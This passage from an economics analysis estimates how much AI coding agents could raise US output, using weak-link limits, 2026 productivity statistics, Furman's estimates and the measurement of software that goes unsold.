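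The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. It falls to 0.4% at an elasticity of 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production, and rises to 3.7% at 0.75. At one or above, there is no limit. Nobody has measured how easily software can replace everything else in the economy, so 1.2% is an illustration of the argument rather than a forecast.

The formula also assumes that the effort spent on all other tasks stays fixed, which leaves the replaced developers idle. If they all moved to equally valuable work, the limit would roughly double, to 2.4%. The limit depends even more on s, the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks. If AI fully automated tasks that make up 30% of spending, the limit under the original formula would be a 43% rise in output. A small effect from coding agents therefore doesn't imply a small effect from AI in general.

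### Other industries and faster research

Both methods value software by what people spend on making it, and some software is worth far more than that. A hospital might pay $1 million for a scheduling system that saves it $5 million, but it would have bought that system even before agents existed. Agents make it worthwhile to buy software that was not quite worth its old price, such as a tool worth $80,000 whose price has fallen from $100,000 to $50,000. The hospital gains $30,000 from that tool, compared with $4 million from the scheduling system.

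The estimate is more clearly too low when people who didn't pay for the software also benefit. If a company publishes a library that makes thousands of other programs faster, the company's spending on the library understates its value.

Research could matter more because it can raise growth every year. If better research software added 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, output would be about 1% higher after ten years. That is nearly as much as the weak-link limit for unlimited software, and the gain would keep growing. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, and their examples include AI research that uses coding agents. But research also has weak links. A biologist whose analysis takes an hour instead of a week may still have to wait a month for cells to grow.

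### What the productivity statistics show

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%. The 0.3-percentage-point revision is larger than the whole effect of making every developer 20% more productive, so these statistics could easily miss a gain of that size.

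Growth of 2.4% is also fairly ordinary. Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. The latest figure is higher than the 1.5% average between 2007 and 2019, but most of the improvement came before coding agents. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the improvement probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. One quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, particularly since manufacturing productivity fell and the figures don't measure AI's contribution.

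The San Francisco Federal Reserve's estimate of total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms use their existing workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites this estimate and concludes that the apparent technology boom disappears after the adjustment. However, total factor productivity also subtracts the contribution of new equipment, so people and machines working harder may not explain the whole difference.

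Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, wrote in November 2026 that there were signs of productivity gains from AI but that they were "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. That would be worth about $170 billion a year, roughly twice what a 20% gain for every developer would add. If both figures are about right, much of AI's contribution must come from outside software development.

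These gains are easy to confuse with the effects of building data centres. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These effects come from people spending more, so they would appear even if the data centres never made anyone more productive. The effect on GDP is small because the US imports most of the equipment. In the model, the extra spending also lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, so the national totals could hide some jobs lost to AI.

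Weak statistics in 2026 don't rule out large gains later. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) says that technologies with many uses usually get better and cheaper first, which leads to wide adoption and investment, and that measurable productivity gains follow later. Preparation can also lower measured productivity at first, as in the J-curve. But both arguments weaken the longer widespread use continues without a visible gain.

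### Software that the statistics miss

Much of the software that agents help to write is never sold. When a firm builds a tool for its own staff, statisticians have no sale price to use, so they generally value the tool by what it cost to make. If a team that costs $10 million a year builds 50 tools one year and 100 the next, the recorded spending is $10 million in both years. The extra tools count as extra output only if the statisticians' price index reflects the lower cost of each tool.

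The gain may still appear elsewhere, for example as higher output per hour if the new tools let the firm process the same number of orders in fewer hours. The statistics may not capture the gain at all if the tools make the work more pleasant or prevent a rare disaster.

Programs that people make for themselves can reduce recorded output. Someone who cancels a $500 subscription and spends $40 on an agent to build a replacement lowers measured spending by $460, though she may prefer her own version. Statisticians can also mistake better quality for inflation, for example if a program costs 10% more because it has a useful AI feature and they treat the whole increase as a price rise.

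These gaps would have to be very large to change the overall picture. One percent of US GDP is about $340 billion, so the value of uncounted software would have had to rise by that much in a single year to add a percentage point to last year's growth. That is 84% of the assumed cost of employing every developer in the country. Adding even a tenth of a point would require a rise of $34 billion. A million personal applications made with agents, each worth $1,000 a year to its users, would total $1 billion, or 0.003% of GDP.

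Internal company software could plausibly add more, since a single tool might save a large firm millions of dollars. But much of that saving should appear in the firm's costs or hours, and so reach the statistics indirectly. And if the statistics missed the same amount of software each year, say $300 billion, they would understate output but give almost the right growth rate.
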